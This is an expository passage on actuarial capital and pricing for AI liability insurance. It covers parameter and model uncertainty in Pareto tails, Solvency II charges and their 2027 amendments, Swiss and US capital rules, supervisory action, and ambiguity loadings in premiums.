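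An insurer that underestimates the probability of a catastrophe may not discover the mistake until the loss that ruins it. Suppose an insurer covers a $1 billion catastrophe that it believes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and charges $1.2 million a year. The true chance is 1 in 50. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be 98% likely if the insurer were right and 67% likely if it were wrong, so they provide little evidence that its estimate is correct. They would probably still make the insurer more confident, and customers would ask for a discount. Even without a discount, the insurer would have collected only $24 million in premiums after those twenty years, and the first claim would cost $1 billion.

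### Capital set from a short loss record

Annual repricing also can't help with the year already under way, which is the year a one-year solvency test covers. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, ask how often an insurer fails such a test when it doesn't know the true parameters of its loss distribution and has to estimate them from a few past losses.

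The effect is easiest to work out for Pareto losses with a known minimum. Measure every loss as a multiple of that minimum, so that the chance of a loss above y is y^(−α). The natural logarithm of such a loss then follows an exponential distribution with average 1/α. The standard estimate of 1/α is simply m, the average logarithm of the n past losses. To survive all but 1 year in 200, the insurer holds the capital that its fitted curve recommends:

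K = 200^m = e^(5.298m),

where 5.298 is the natural logarithm of 200.

The true probability that next year's loss exceeds the insurer's capital K is K^(−α), or e^(−5.298αm), where m is the insurer's estimate of 1/α. This probability is 0.5% if the estimate is exactly right, 2.4% if it is 30% too low, and 0.1% if it is 30% too high. If the two errors are equally likely, the average probability is about 1.3%, which is above 0.5% because having too little capital adds more failures than having too much prevents.

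The exact failure rate follows from averaging over every loss record the insurer might have had. The quantity αm is the average of n independent draws from an exponential distribution with average 1. For one such draw E, the average value of e^(−sE) is 1/(1 + s). Here s is 5.298/n and there are n draws, so the failure rate is

(1 + 5.298/n)^(−n).

The insurer believes that it fails once in 200 years, or 0.5% of the time. With 5 past losses on record, it fails 2.7% of the time, or about once in 37 years. The rate falls to 1.4% with 10 losses and 0.9% with 20, and it approaches 0.5% only as the record becomes long.

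The true tail index does not appear in this formula, so anyone can calculate the failure rate without knowing it. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that the same is true for many common distributions, and that exponential losses give exactly the same failure rates as Pareto losses. A heavy tail therefore doesn't make this kind of mistake more frequent.

Estimating more parameters makes failure more likely. With 10 losses and a target failure rate of 0.5%, an insurer that fits a lognormal distribution, which has two unknown parameters, fails 2.2% of the time. One that fits a Weibull distribution by the standard maximum likelihood method fails 4.4% of the time, nearly nine times its target. Changing only the estimation method can roughly halve the Weibull failure rate, to 2.3%.

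### What it costs to get back to 0.5%

Since the insurer knows how far its failure rate will exceed the target, it can compensate by setting a stricter target. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculate how strict it should be. To survive all but 1 year in 200, an insurer with 10 past losses has to hold enough capital for a 1-in-1,080 year on its fitted curve. With 5 past losses, it has to hold enough for a 1-in-12,400 year.

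They prefer a second method that leads to the same capital in this case. The insurer treats 1/α as uncertain, starts from a neutral prior (its beliefs before seeing any data), updates it with past losses, and averages the loss curves over the values that remain plausible to get a predictive distribution. This lets a supervisor ask every insurer for the same 99.5% level, whereas the first method would require a different level for each one.

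Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Parameter uncertainty and residual estimation risk*, give the corrected capital for the Pareto case as

K = e^(mn(200^(1/n) − 1)).

The table shows the cost when the insurer's estimated tail index is 1.5. Without any correction, the insurer would hold capital of 34 times the minimum loss in every row. The last column is based on a minimum loss of $10 million.

| Past losses | Failure rate without the correction | Corrected capital, in minimum losses | Corrected capital in dollars |
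|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57% | 38 | $380 million |
| 20 | 0.9% | 57 | $570 million |
| 10 | 1.4% | 105 | $1.1 billion |
| 5 | 2.7% | 536 | $5.4 billion |
| 3 | 4.7% | 16,000 | $160 billion |
| 2 | 7.5% | 41 million | $410 trillion |
| 1 | 16% | about 4 × 10^57 | – |

An insurer with exponential losses has to make the same correction to its confidence level, but it needs relatively little extra capital because its tail is thin. With 5 past losses, its capital rises by about 80%, while that of the insurer with heavy-tailed Pareto losses rises almost sixteenfold.

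With 10 or 20 comparable losses, parameter uncertainty makes cover more expensive, but an insurer could still offer it. With 3 or fewer, the method gives unusable answers. A supervisor who saw the last two rows would presumably ignore the formula and look for other information.

Bignozzi and Tsanakas also define residual estimation risk, the extra capital an insurer must add to meet the required standard once it allows for errors in its own estimate. If the standard is the average loss between the 99.5th and 99.7th percentiles and losses are Pareto with a tail index of 2, an insurer with 20 past observations must add about 24% of the capital it should hold above its expected loss. With 100 observations, it must add 7.5%. In their simulations, using the predictive distribution reduces the extra capital to less than 1%.

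They choose that unusual standard because the predictive distribution for Pareto losses has an infinite mean, even when the true mean is finite. Any measure that averages the worst 5% of losses, such as the CVaR in Xu and colleagues' premium formula, would then be infinite too. Value at Risk stays finite because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold.

The method of correcting for uncertain parameters also matters. Fröhlich and Weng (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II*, study reserve risk, the danger that past accidents will cost more than the insurer has set aside for them. Bootstrapping is a common way to allow for parameter uncertainty. The insurer simulates many artificial loss records from its fitted model, re-estimates the parameters from each one and uses the spread of the estimates to measure its uncertainty. Fröhlich and Weng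 show that this method falls short of the 99.5% level even in a simple model with normally distributed errors.

The Pareto example helps explain why. With 5 past losses, the true value of 1/α is more than double the insurer's estimate in about 11% of cases. When the insurer simulates new records from its fitted curve, the new estimate is more than double the old one in only 3% of cases. The simulated estimates are spread around the insurer's estimate differently from the true value, so they understate the chance that the tail is much heavier than the insurer estimated.

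Fröhlich and Weng propose the inversion method, which works backwards from the observed data to the parameter values that could have produced them. In their experiments it comes close to the required 99.5%. Bignozzi and Tsanakas do get good results from a bootstrap, but they use it to simulate the insurer's capital shortfall, which they then add to its requirement.

All these corrections work on average across many insurers. An insurer whose few past losses all happened to be mild will still hold too little capital after the correction, and it can't tell this from its own data. A supervisor of a hundred independent insurers can accept that some will be unlucky, but with a single AI catastrophe insurer there would be no others to average over.

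Sharing data helps, and Trout and colleagues hope AI insurers will do it. Gerrard and Tsanakas examine two insurers with independent losses from the same distribution. If each has 5 past losses, combining them cuts each insurer's failure rate from 2.7% to 1.4%. But both then rely on the same estimate, so they tend to be wrong together. The chance that both fail in the same year stays at 0.07%, and if one fails, the chance that the other does too is about 5%. In Gerrard and Tsanakas's examples, combining the data never makes a joint failure more likely.

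### Not knowing the right model

Every correction so far assumes that the insurer has chosen the right family of loss distributions and is unsure only of its parameters. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: chance within a given model, the values of its parameters and the model itself. According to the abstract, actuaries usually treat only the first rigorously.

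Two models can agree closely on ordinary losses and differ widely on rare ones. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1 and half of all losses are below about 1.6. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and an exponential distribution that starts at 1 can both fit these facts. The 1-in-200 loss is 34 under the Pareto and 5.5 under the exponential. Even if the Pareto is correct, there is a 45% chance that ten past losses would all be below 5.5. An insurer with that record could reasonably choose the exponential and hold about a sixth of the capital it needs.

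More data doesn't necessarily eliminate a capital shortfall, because an insurer that assumes the wrong family of loss distributions only gets better estimates of that family's parameters. In one of Bignozzi and Tsanakas's simulations, the true losses have moderately heavy tails but the insurer assumes a normal distribution. With 50 observations, its shortfall is 10% of the capital it should hold above the expected loss, and with 1,000 observations it is still 4.7%. When the insurer uses the correct family, the shortfall falls from 5.4% with 50 observations to 0.4% with 1,000.

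No formula in this section corrects for choosing the wrong model. Fröhlich and Weng set this problem aside. Gerrard and Tsanakas do too, and they say their failure rates may therefore be a "best-case scenario".

An insurer could fit several families of loss distributions and use the most pessimistic, or weight them by how plausible it thinks they are. Either approach helps if one of the families is roughly right. But with few data, the weights mostly reflect the insurer's own judgment, and the most pessimistic family usually gives no finite answer, because ten observations will often fail to rule out a Pareto tail index of 1 or below, which implies infinite expected losses.

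### With no catastrophic AI losses on record

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a tail index. The corrected capital formula produced an absurd answer with one past loss, and with none it has no value for m and gives no answer. The neutral prior can't replace the missing data, because it isn't a proper probability distribution until it has been updated on at least one loss.

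The years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about frequency. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, the 3/n rule for clean test runs also applies to clean years, so after four of them an insurer can rule out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 200 years would take about 600 clean years. A constant rate is also doubtful, since newer models can do things that the models of four years ago could not.

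Changing risks also shrink the usable record of smaller losses. Gerrard and Tsanakas point out that much of a company's long history may become irrelevant once its risks have changed, and that discarding those data raises its capital requirement. For an AI insurer, 50 claims from models that nobody uses any more may be less informative than 10 from current ones.

An insurer could extrapolate from the AI losses that have already occurred, but this assumes that the process behind refund errors and copyright claims also produces pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. It could instead borrow data from nuclear accidents, cyberattacks or natural pandemics. That would give it a reasonable sample size, but it would have to assume that AI catastrophes resemble those events. Both methods replace measurable parameter uncertainty with model uncertainty that the insurer can't measure.

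The insurer then has to rely on expert judgment. Suppose its advisers think there is a 90% chance that catastrophes are rare enough for its premium to cover them and a 10% chance that they are not. Its ultimate ruin probability is then at least 10%, a floor that comes directly from the advisers' estimate. The ruin model is still useful for showing which opinions matter. The advisers' views on whether expected claims could exceed the premium and whether the tail index could be close to 1 matter much more than their best guess at the average loss.

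The problem is less severe for ordinary AI claims, such as those over chatbot errors or data leaks, because insurers may soon have dozens of comparable settlements. With 20 losses, the correction in the table raises capital by about two thirds. How much customers would pay for that extra capital depends on the return its investors demand.

For larger risks, policy limits spare the insurer from estimating the tail. Ten policies that each pay at most $50 million a year in total, including legal costs, can't cost the insurer more than $500 million a year, whatever the tail index is. Losses above those limits have no such cap, so whoever bears them still needs the tail probabilities, which nobody knows.

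## What solvency rules make an insurer hold against AI liability

An insurer that can't estimate the tail of its losses still has to meet a capital requirement. Most EU insurers calculate theirs with the Solvency II standard formula, which multiplies simple measures of the business, such as premium income, by factors that are the same for every company. The formula is meant to produce enough capital to cover losses in all but 1 year in 200. It has no separate category for AI, so an AI liability policy counts as ordinary liability insurance.

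### Premium and reserve risk

The first charge covers reserve risk and premium risk, the danger that next year's claims will cost more than the insurer expects. For general liability, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) sets a standard deviation of 14% for premium risk and 11% for reserve risk. The charge is

3 · √(a² + ab + b²)

where a is 14% of yearly premium and b is 11% of the reserves, the money set aside for past claims. The multiple of three is roughly right for a lognormal distribution, a common choice for claims. If a year's claims have a standard deviation of 14%, the 1-in-200 year is about 42% above average.

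The 14% is based on the past results of ordinary European liability insurers. The formula uses the same figure for a book of AI agents as for a book of shops and restaurants.

### The liability catastrophe charge

The second charge is for a man-made catastrophe. EIOPA's *Liability risk sub-module*, the EU insurance authority's text of Article 133, calculates the loss as a fixed factor times the premium the insurer will earn over the next 12 months. *Annex XI* (2020) of the regulation sets the factor at 100% for professional malpractice cover and 160% for employers' liability and directors' and officers' liability.

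Policy limits affect the calculated number of claims but not the size of the catastrophe loss. The insurer divides the loss by 1.15 times its largest limit and takes the next whole number as the number of claims, which affects how much its reinsurance would pay. An insurer that doubled every limit without raising its premiums would calculate the same loss before reinsurance.

### A book with €2 billion of limits

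Suppose an insurer sells 80 AI liability policies, each with a €25 million limit, so its limits total €2 billion, and collects €100 million in yearly premium. It buys no reinsurance and classes the policies as professional liability, so the catastrophe factor is 100%. The table shows its capital requirement under the rules that apply from January 30, 2027, first for a new book and then for one with €200 million of reserves. The table excludes charges for investments and operational failures.

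| | New book | Book with €200 million of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Premium and reserve risk | €42 million | €94 million |
| Liability catastrophe | €100 million | €100 million |
| Sum of the two | €142 million | €194 million |
| Requirement after diversification credit | €118 million | €154 million |
| Loss if one event hits a quarter of the limits | €500 million | €500 million |

The formula gives a diversification credit because both kinds of loss are unlikely to be at their worst in the same year. It assumes a correlation of 25% between them.

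The formula's catastrophe consists of four full-limit claims, but an event that hit a quarter of the limits would produce 20. The €118 million of capital required for the new book would pay fewer than five of those claims, and even the capital required for the larger book would fall almost €350 million short of paying all 20.

The formula works much better when claims are independent. Suppose each policy has a 3.25% chance of a full claim each year, expected claims are €65 million, and the insurer has €25 million of expenses. In a 1-in-200 year, the insurer then faces seven claims, totalling €175 million. Premiums left after expenses cover €75 million of that, and the €118 million of capital is enough to cover the remaining €100 million. So whether the formula requires enough capital depends almost entirely on whether one cause can lead to claims on many policies at once.

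### Credit for being a large insurer

A large insurer would need much less extra capital to sell the same policies. EIOPA's *Man-made catastrophe risk sub-module* combines the liability charge with those for motor, marine, aviation, fire and credit insurance by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. EIOPA combines man-made catastrophes with natural ones in the same way.

If the insurer already has a €1 billion charge for windstorms, adding the €100 million liability charge for its AI book raises the total catastrophe requirement by only €5 million, to €1.005 billion.

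Some diversification credit is reasonable, because a fault in an AI model is unrelated to a windstorm. But the square-root rule suits losses that are normally distributed, or heavy-tailed with a tail index of 2. If both losses had a tail index of 1.5, the true 1-in-200 loss would rise by about €21 million, and as the index approached 1 the increase would approach the full €100 million. At these sizes the difference would matter little to a company with more than €1 billion of capital. It would matter more if the insurer kept growing the AI book because the rule required so little extra capital for it.

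### When the policies are too cheap

Critics of premium-based capital charges object that an insurer that underprices its policies also has to hold too little capital. In the worked example, if a price war halved the premium on the new book to €50 million while the risks and limits stayed the same, the capital requirement would also halve, to €59 million.

| | Premium of €100 million | Premium of €50 million |
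|---|---|---|
| Premium left after expenses | €75 million | €25 million |
| Required capital | €118 million | €59 million |
| Money available for claims | €193 million | €84 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year, if independent | €175 million | €175 million |

The insurer with the adequate price survives the bad year, and the other is €91 million short.

Other parts of Solvency II partly correct this. An insurer must value its policies at their expected cost, so one that knew its claims would average €65 million would have to book a €40 million loss at once and hold its €59 million on top. It would still be €51 million short. The premium-risk charge also uses the higher of last year's and next year's premium, which delays the reduction by a year. As claims arrive, the reserves grow with their actual cost, and the reserve-risk charge grows with the reserves.

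All of these corrections depend on the insurer estimating claims accurately. An insurer that underprices AI liability has usually underestimated the claims, so it won't book the €40 million loss. Because liability claims settle slowly, the mistake may not show up in its reserves for years.

The problem is worst for remote layers, where the premium is tiny compared with the limit. Suppose a mandate requires a €20 billion policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full claim each year. If the insurer charges twice the expected cost, the premium is €40 million, and the formula requires about €47 million of capital, or 0.2% of the limit. This is legal because a 1-in-1,000 loss lies outside the 1-in-200 standard.

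### What changes in 2027

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) amends the formula, effective January 30, 2027. It leaves the factors for general liability and liability catastrophes unchanged. It revises the factors for floods, windstorms, hail and earthquakes, citing new data and models, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

Four of the changes matter for an AI book:

- Today every general liability insurer gets a 20% cut in the premium-risk factor, whether or not it buys reinsurance that pays the part of a loss above a set amount. From 2027, only insurers with such reinsurance get the cut. Without it, the requirement for the new book in the example rises from €113 million to €118 million.
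- The formula will recognise adverse development covers, in which a reinsurer pays if old claims grow beyond an agreed total. In the formula's bad year, €200 million of reserves grow by €66 million. A cover that starts at €210 million would pay €56 million of that.
- Reductions in capital must match the risk that the insurer has really passed on.
- A government scheme that acts as reinsurer of last resort will count as a reinsurer if it meets certain conditions. An insurer could then get capital relief for a state backstop on AI losses.

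The third change addresses a loophole. Suppose the insurer with the new book buys reinsurance that pays everything above €5 million on each claim, but only for the first four claims in a year, the same number as in the formula's catastrophe. The catastrophe charge falls from €100 million to €20 million, and the whole requirement from €118 million to about €43 million. But an event that hits a quarter of the limits would still cost the insurer €420 million, down from €500 million. A supervisor could use the new rule to refuse part of the reduction in required capital.

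The amendments also lower the risk margin, an amount insurers hold on top of expected claims to pay for the capital that backs old policies until the last claim closes. The assumed yearly cost of that capital becomes 4.75%, which cuts the margin by about 21%, and a further adjustment reduces it more for claims that take a long time to settle. Insurers with long-running liabilities, which would include those covering AI liability, benefit most.

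The European Commission also accepts that past data can mislead. Insurers will have to avoid relying too heavily on past events when they estimate the effects of climate change, and to use scenarios where appropriate. This duty covers only climate change, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to AI, because last year's claims may come from models that no longer exist.

### The Swiss test and American risk-based capital

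The Swiss Solvency Test instead requires enough capital to cover the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so the requirement depends on the size of the worst losses as well as their frequency. The table uses the same 80 policies and adds an event that costs €500 million in the year it happens.

| Yearly chance of the event | Claims exceeded in only 1 year in 200 (EU) | Average claims in the worst 1% of years (Switzerland) |
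|---|---|---|
| None | €175 million | €190 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €200 million | €223 million |
| 1 in 250 | €225 million | €320 million |
| 1 in 167 | €500 million | €384 million |

The EU measure barely changes until the event's probability passes 1 in 200, and then it more than doubles. The Swiss measure rises steadily with the probability and also depends on the event's severity. If the 1-in-250 event hit all €2 billion of limits, the EU figure would stay at €225 million while the Swiss figure would rise to €920 million.

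The Swiss approach is therefore better suited to rare AI events, but it still requires the insurer to estimate their probability. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 when it is higher will hold too little capital under either system.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate their rules, designed its risk-based capital formula to identify weak companies early, not to meet a stated probability of survival. The formula applies factors to premiums, reserves and investments and combines most of the results with a square root, as the EU does. A company whose capital falls below the resulting total must give its regulator a recovery plan. If its capital falls below 35% of that total, the regulator must take control.

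The American premium charge depends partly on the insurer's own ratio of claims to premiums, so an insurer that has underpriced for years faces a higher charge. The EU formula makes no such adjustment. A new AI insurer, however, has no claims record. The separate American catastrophe charge is for natural disasters, so an American insurer with the same 80 policies would have no equivalent of the €100 million liability catastrophe charge.

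### Internal models, own-risk assessments and add-ons

Solvency II gives insurers and supervisors three ways to deal with risks that the formula misses.

An insurer can ask its supervisor to approve an internal model, which replaces all or part of the formula with the insurer's own estimate of the 1-in-200 loss. A model of the AI book could include the €500 million event. The insurer would need about €150 million of capital after premiums and expenses if the event had a 1 in 250 chance, and €425 million if it had a 1 in 167 chance. Nobody can distinguish between those two probabilities using the available evidence, and the insurer has a strong reason to prefer the lower one. It also has little reason to apply for a model if the result would be far above the formula's €118 million.

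Every insurer must also carry out an own-risk and solvency assessment at least once a year. The insurer must judge how much capital it needs, including for risks outside the formula, and send the results to its supervisor. An AI scenario suits this assessment because the insurer can work out what would happen if a quarter of its limits paid out without estimating how likely that is. The assessment doesn't set the legal capital requirement, so its value depends on whether the board responds by cutting limits or buying reinsurance. Under the 2027 amendments, insurers' regular reports to supervisors must also describe their risk concentrations and any they expect to build up. Many policies that depend on one AI model would be an example.

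Finally, a supervisor can impose a capital add-on if an insurer's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions. To cover the €500 million event, the add-on for the new book would have to be about €307 million. But the legal target is still the 1-in-200 loss, so the supervisor would have to argue that the event is more likely than 1 in 200. The insurer could challenge the supervisor's estimate, and neither side would have much data.

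### What a 1-in-200 figure is worth

A working party of British actuaries formed because its members feared that quoting 1-in-200 figures under Solvency II was, perhaps unintentionally, giving people false confidence in insurers' strength.

Some risks are mainly a modelling challenge, with plenty of data and a well-understood system, while others involve much uncertainty that can't go into a model. Car insurance is close to the first kind and AI catastrophes are close to the second. An estimated 1-in-200 chance of failure looks the same in both cases, but estimation error alone can make the real chance much higher.

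The working party's main warning comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks priced bundles of mortgages with models that relied on data from years when few borrowers defaulted and made fragile assumptions about how correlated defaults would be. An AI insurer that sets its capital using data from the quiet years up to 2026 could make both mistakes.

The actuaries recommend continuing to use models while saying clearly what they leave out and planning for the possibility that they are wrong. An AI insurer could follow that advice by keeping limits low, selling one-year policies and arranging extra capital before it needs it. These steps would improve its chances of surviving a mistake in the model more than they would change its 1-in-200 figure.

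Malinovskii objects to Value at Risk, the measure behind the EU figure, and quotes another critic, Floreani, who calls it "simply wrong". The working party's complaint also applies to the Swiss average, which would give false confidence if the insurer had guessed the probabilities.

### What supervisors have done about AI

Supervisors have paid more attention to how insurers use AI than to the AI risks they insure. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. In 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, published a paper on supervising AI, and EIOPA issued an opinion on how insurers should govern their AI systems. These documents deal with matters such as unfair pricing and poor oversight of algorithms, and don't set capital requirements for AI liability policies.

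The insurance market has done more on the liability side. In January 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) published scenarios showing how AI could lead to claims under different types of policy. In one scenario for directors' and officers' cover, a company makes a bad strategic decision because of an AI's faulty analysis, and investors sue when its share price falls. In others, trading algorithms cause heavy losses, a money-laundering check misses criminal activity, or an AI discriminates when approving health insurance claims.

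These scenarios help an underwriter see that a policy covers AI even if the wording never mentions it. But each of the directors' scenarios concerns only one company. To use them in a capital calculation, an insurer would have to estimate how many of its customers could suffer the same failure in the same year and how much each would claim.

A supervisor's next step could be to stress test insurers for AI liability, as the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has done for cyber risk. In its 2022 stress test, the PRA asked general insurers to estimate their losses from cyber scenarios that included a cloud outage and a widespread ransomware attack. By early December 2026, none of the PRA, EIOPA, the NAIC or the IAIS appeared to have published a similar test for AI liability.

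Supervisors could start with a data call, asking every insurer for its total limits on policies that cover AI losses, either explicitly or by not excluding them, and for the share that depends on each major model provider. Insurers may struggle to answer, since many don't know which customers use AI. But they could start without estimating any probabilities, and the totals would show whether €500 million is a realistic loss for a single event or far too low.

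## How much extra premium uncertainty adds

Insurers pay investors for the capital they provide and recover that cost from customers. When nobody knows how likely a loss is, the premium can rise because the insurer may expect more claims and may hold more capital in case its estimate is wrong.

### The parts of a premium

In the usual pricing model, an insurer earns as much profit as it can while keeping its yearly chance of ruin below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%. The lowest premium it will accept for a new policy is

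premium = expected claims + expenses + k × extra capital

The extra capital is how much more the insurer has to hold because of the new policy. The cost of capital, k, is the yearly return investors want for putting a dollar at risk, beyond what the dollar earns in safe investments.

Suppose an insurer's only policy has a 10% chance of a claim each year, and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of $100 million. Expected claims are $10 million a year. The chance that the loss exceeds K million dollars is 10% × e^(−K/100), which equals 0.5% when K is 100 × ln 20, or about $300 million. If investors want 8%, that capital costs $24 million a year, and the premium is $34 million before expenses. (The premium would help to pay a claim, so the insurer could manage with about a tenth less capital.)

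### When the estimates disagree

Suppose the insurer's advisers put the chance of a claim anywhere between 1% and 19%, which economists call an ambiguous probability. Expected claims are still $10 million if the insurer finds every value in that range equally plausible.

Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, proposed that an insurer should hold enough capital to stay within its ruin limit under every estimate. The 19% estimate then sets the capital, which rises to $364 million. The journal version, Dietz and Walker's *Ambiguity and insurance* (2016), is less strict. The insurer gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to the highest estimate of its ruin probability and the remaining weight to the lowest. It then holds the smallest capital K for which

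w × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed K) + (1 − w) × (lowest estimate) ≤ 0.5%.

In the example, this works out as K = 100 × ln(p/0.5%), where p = w × 19% + (1 − w) × 1%.

| Weight on the worst estimate | Weighted chance of a claim | Capital | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $69 million | $15.5 million |
| 0.25 | 5.5% | $240 million | $29.2 million |
| 0.5 | 10% | $300 million | $34.0 million |
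| 0.75 | 14.5% | $337 million | $36.9 million |
| 1 | 19% | $364 million | $39.1 million |

A policy with a known 10% chance of a claim costs $34 million, so the uncertain policy costs more only if w is above one half. Dietz and Walker prove this for any range of estimates symmetric around a central one. The uncertainty loading therefore depends on the insurer's caution as well as the evidence, so two insurers with the same advisers could quote $29 million and $39 million.

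The advisers disagree by a factor of 19, but the most cautious insurer charges only 15% more than it would for the known risk, because the claim sizes have a thin tail. If they had a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, that insurer would need 53% more capital than for the known risk, instead of 21% more.

The loading also depends on what else the insurer covers. Suppose its existing policies produce yearly losses with a standard deviation of $100 million, and it adds an unrelated policy with a standard deviation of $30 million. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the combined standard deviation is only $104 million, and the extra capital for bad luck is about $11 million. Now suppose the advisers also disagree about the new policy's average loss, by $20 million either side of the middle, and the adviser most pessimistic about it is also the most pessimistic about the existing policies.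 None of this disagreement cancels out, so in Dietz and Walker's pricing formula the most cautious insurer has to add the full $20 million. AI policies may well be like this, since an adviser who thinks AI models are more dangerous than they look will think so for every customer. A policy that pays out if AI progress stalls could instead reduce the insurer's overall uncertainty.

Insurers that use several models often average them, which can lead them to hold less capital than they would without the uncertainty. In the example, the capital requirement is $69 million under the model with a 1% chance of a claim and $364 million under the one with a 19% chance. An insurer that averages the two figures holds $217 million, less than the $300 million it would hold if it knew the chance was 10%. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, which applies Dietz and Walker's rule to hurricane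 models for Florida and Dominica, warns that blending models can make an insurer price as if it preferred ambiguous risks.

The rule's main weakness is that someone has to decide which estimates count. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, objects that theories of this kind take the range of estimates as given, although the size of the range largely determines the capital. If the insurer in the example heard from one more adviser, who put the chance of a claim at 50%, the strictest version of the rule would raise its capital from $364 million to $461 million. Bradley would instead let the range depend on how much confidence the evidence supports. Hurricane insurers already find this hard. Bradley notes that a 2007 assessment in Florida used 972 models, while the standard database has only about 300 storms, a third of them major. AI insurers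 have no past catastrophes to help them rule out bad models.

### What underwriters charge

In several surveys, insurance professionals priced the same risk with a known probability and with an ambiguous one. For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) had professional actuaries advise an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The warranty covered 100,000 computers, and each repair would cost $100. In one version the computers failed independently, and in the other either all of them failed or none did.

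Of the 1,165 actuaries who received the questionnaire, 463 sent back valid answers, with 14 to 22 for each version. The table shows how many times higher the median price was when the probability was ambiguous, based on the medians that Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) reproduce in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*.

| Best estimate of the chance of failure | Computers fail independently | All fail together |
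|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 1.9 times | 9 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2 times |

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, can explain some extra charge in the first column. If nobody knows the common failure rate, failures tend to be many or few together, so total claims vary more. The theory can't explain the extra charge in the second column, where all the computers fail together, because the insurer then faces a single yes-or-no event and only the average probability should matter. At a 1% failure rate, uncertainty raised the median price in that column from about $1.20 to about $11 per computer. The second column most resembles an AI catastrophe, in which one cause produces a very large loss.

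The actuaries' notes and interviews suggest they used simpler methods. They started from the expected loss, then multiplied it by a factor, added an amount for how much losses could vary, or checked that the price kept the chance of ruin below a limit. One actuary who had to price a $100,000 loss with an ambiguous 35% chance wrote "Conf factor" and multiplied the expected loss by 1.25. Six others, all of whom had been given ambiguous probabilities, refused to insure the risks.

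Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. One question described a storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average premium was $17,500 when experts agreed on both figures, $27,000 when they disagreed widely about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was also uncertain. Ambiguity about the probability alone added 54% for the tank and for an unnamed risk, but 19% for an earthquake. Of the 190 companies approached, 43 responded.

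A third survey went to 1,390 reinsurance underwriters, but only 9% sent usable answers. Ambiguity about the probability raised the respondents' prices by 26% to 69%, depending on the risk.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), the best-known experiment on conflicting experts, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for homes facing a $100,000 loss from flood, hurricane or fire. Two modelling firms either agreed that the yearly chance was 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average premiums were 25% higher with the shared range and 30% higher with the conflicting estimates. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that insurers charge more when experts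 disagree than when they give the same range.

But the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the expected loss and still found a significant loading. However, they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250, so the test probably overstates the loading. Median premiums were 50% to 92.5% higher, which is better evidence that many of the insurers charged for ambiguity itself.

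All these prices were hypothetical. *Do consumers benefit from more informed firms?* (Kubitza, 2017) used market data instead and found that American insurers charged the largest safety loadings in lines with few past losses, such as earthquake cover, or with unpredictable human behaviour, such as cover against employee theft. Loadings were smaller in large lines with plenty of data, such as damage to private cars. This fits the surveys, although earthquake insurers also need more capital because one earthquake damages many buildings.

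Kubitza also shows why even an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity needs a loading. Suppose a policy really costs $100, but the insurer is equally likely to estimate the cost at $80 or $120. If it charges its estimate, it either sells 120 policies at $80 and loses $2,400, or sells 80 at $120 and earns $1,600. Customers buy more when the insurer has underestimated the cost, so it has to charge about 4% more than its estimate to break even on average.

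Loadings can also compound. An actuary may raise a price for ambiguity before passing it to an underwriter, who raises it again without knowing about the first increase, and a reinsurer may then add its own charge. Three increases of 25% nearly double the price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each person in the chain disclose their adjustment. This disclosure would be more important for an AI policy with a complicated tower of insurers and reinsurers than for most policies.

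### A $1 billion layer

Suppose any accident large enough to reach a $1 billion layer of a frontier developer's liability cover uses up the whole layer. Advisers put the yearly chance of such an accident between 0.1% and 2%. That range is wide, but insurers have worked with wide ranges before. Kubitza cites a 2017 estimate by the Lloyd's market and the analytics firm Cyence that a hack of a cloud provider would cause losses of between $15.6 billion and $121.4 billion.

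The expected claim is $1 million a year at the low end and $20 million at the high end. If the insurer backs the whole layer with its own capital at a cost of 8%, that adds $80 million a year. If it holds capital equal to 20% of the layer, that adds $16 million. The table leaves out expenses.

| | Chance of 0.1% | Chance of 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claim | $1 million | $20 million | 20 times |
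| Premium with 20% backing | $17 million | $36 million | 2.1 times |
| Premium with full backing | $81 million | $100 million | 1.23 times |

With full backing, a twentyfold difference in risk changes the premium by only about a quarter. An investor or regulator could learn very little from a $90 million quote about whether the developer was safe. The result doesn't depend much on the 8% figure. At 4.75%, the cost of capital that EU rules will assume for the risk margin from 2027, the premium would range from $48.5 million to $67.5 million, a difference of 39%.

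An insurer with full backing is also in much less danger if it doesn't know the probability of a claim. It can pay the claim whichever estimate is right, so it needs the probability only to judge whether it will make money.

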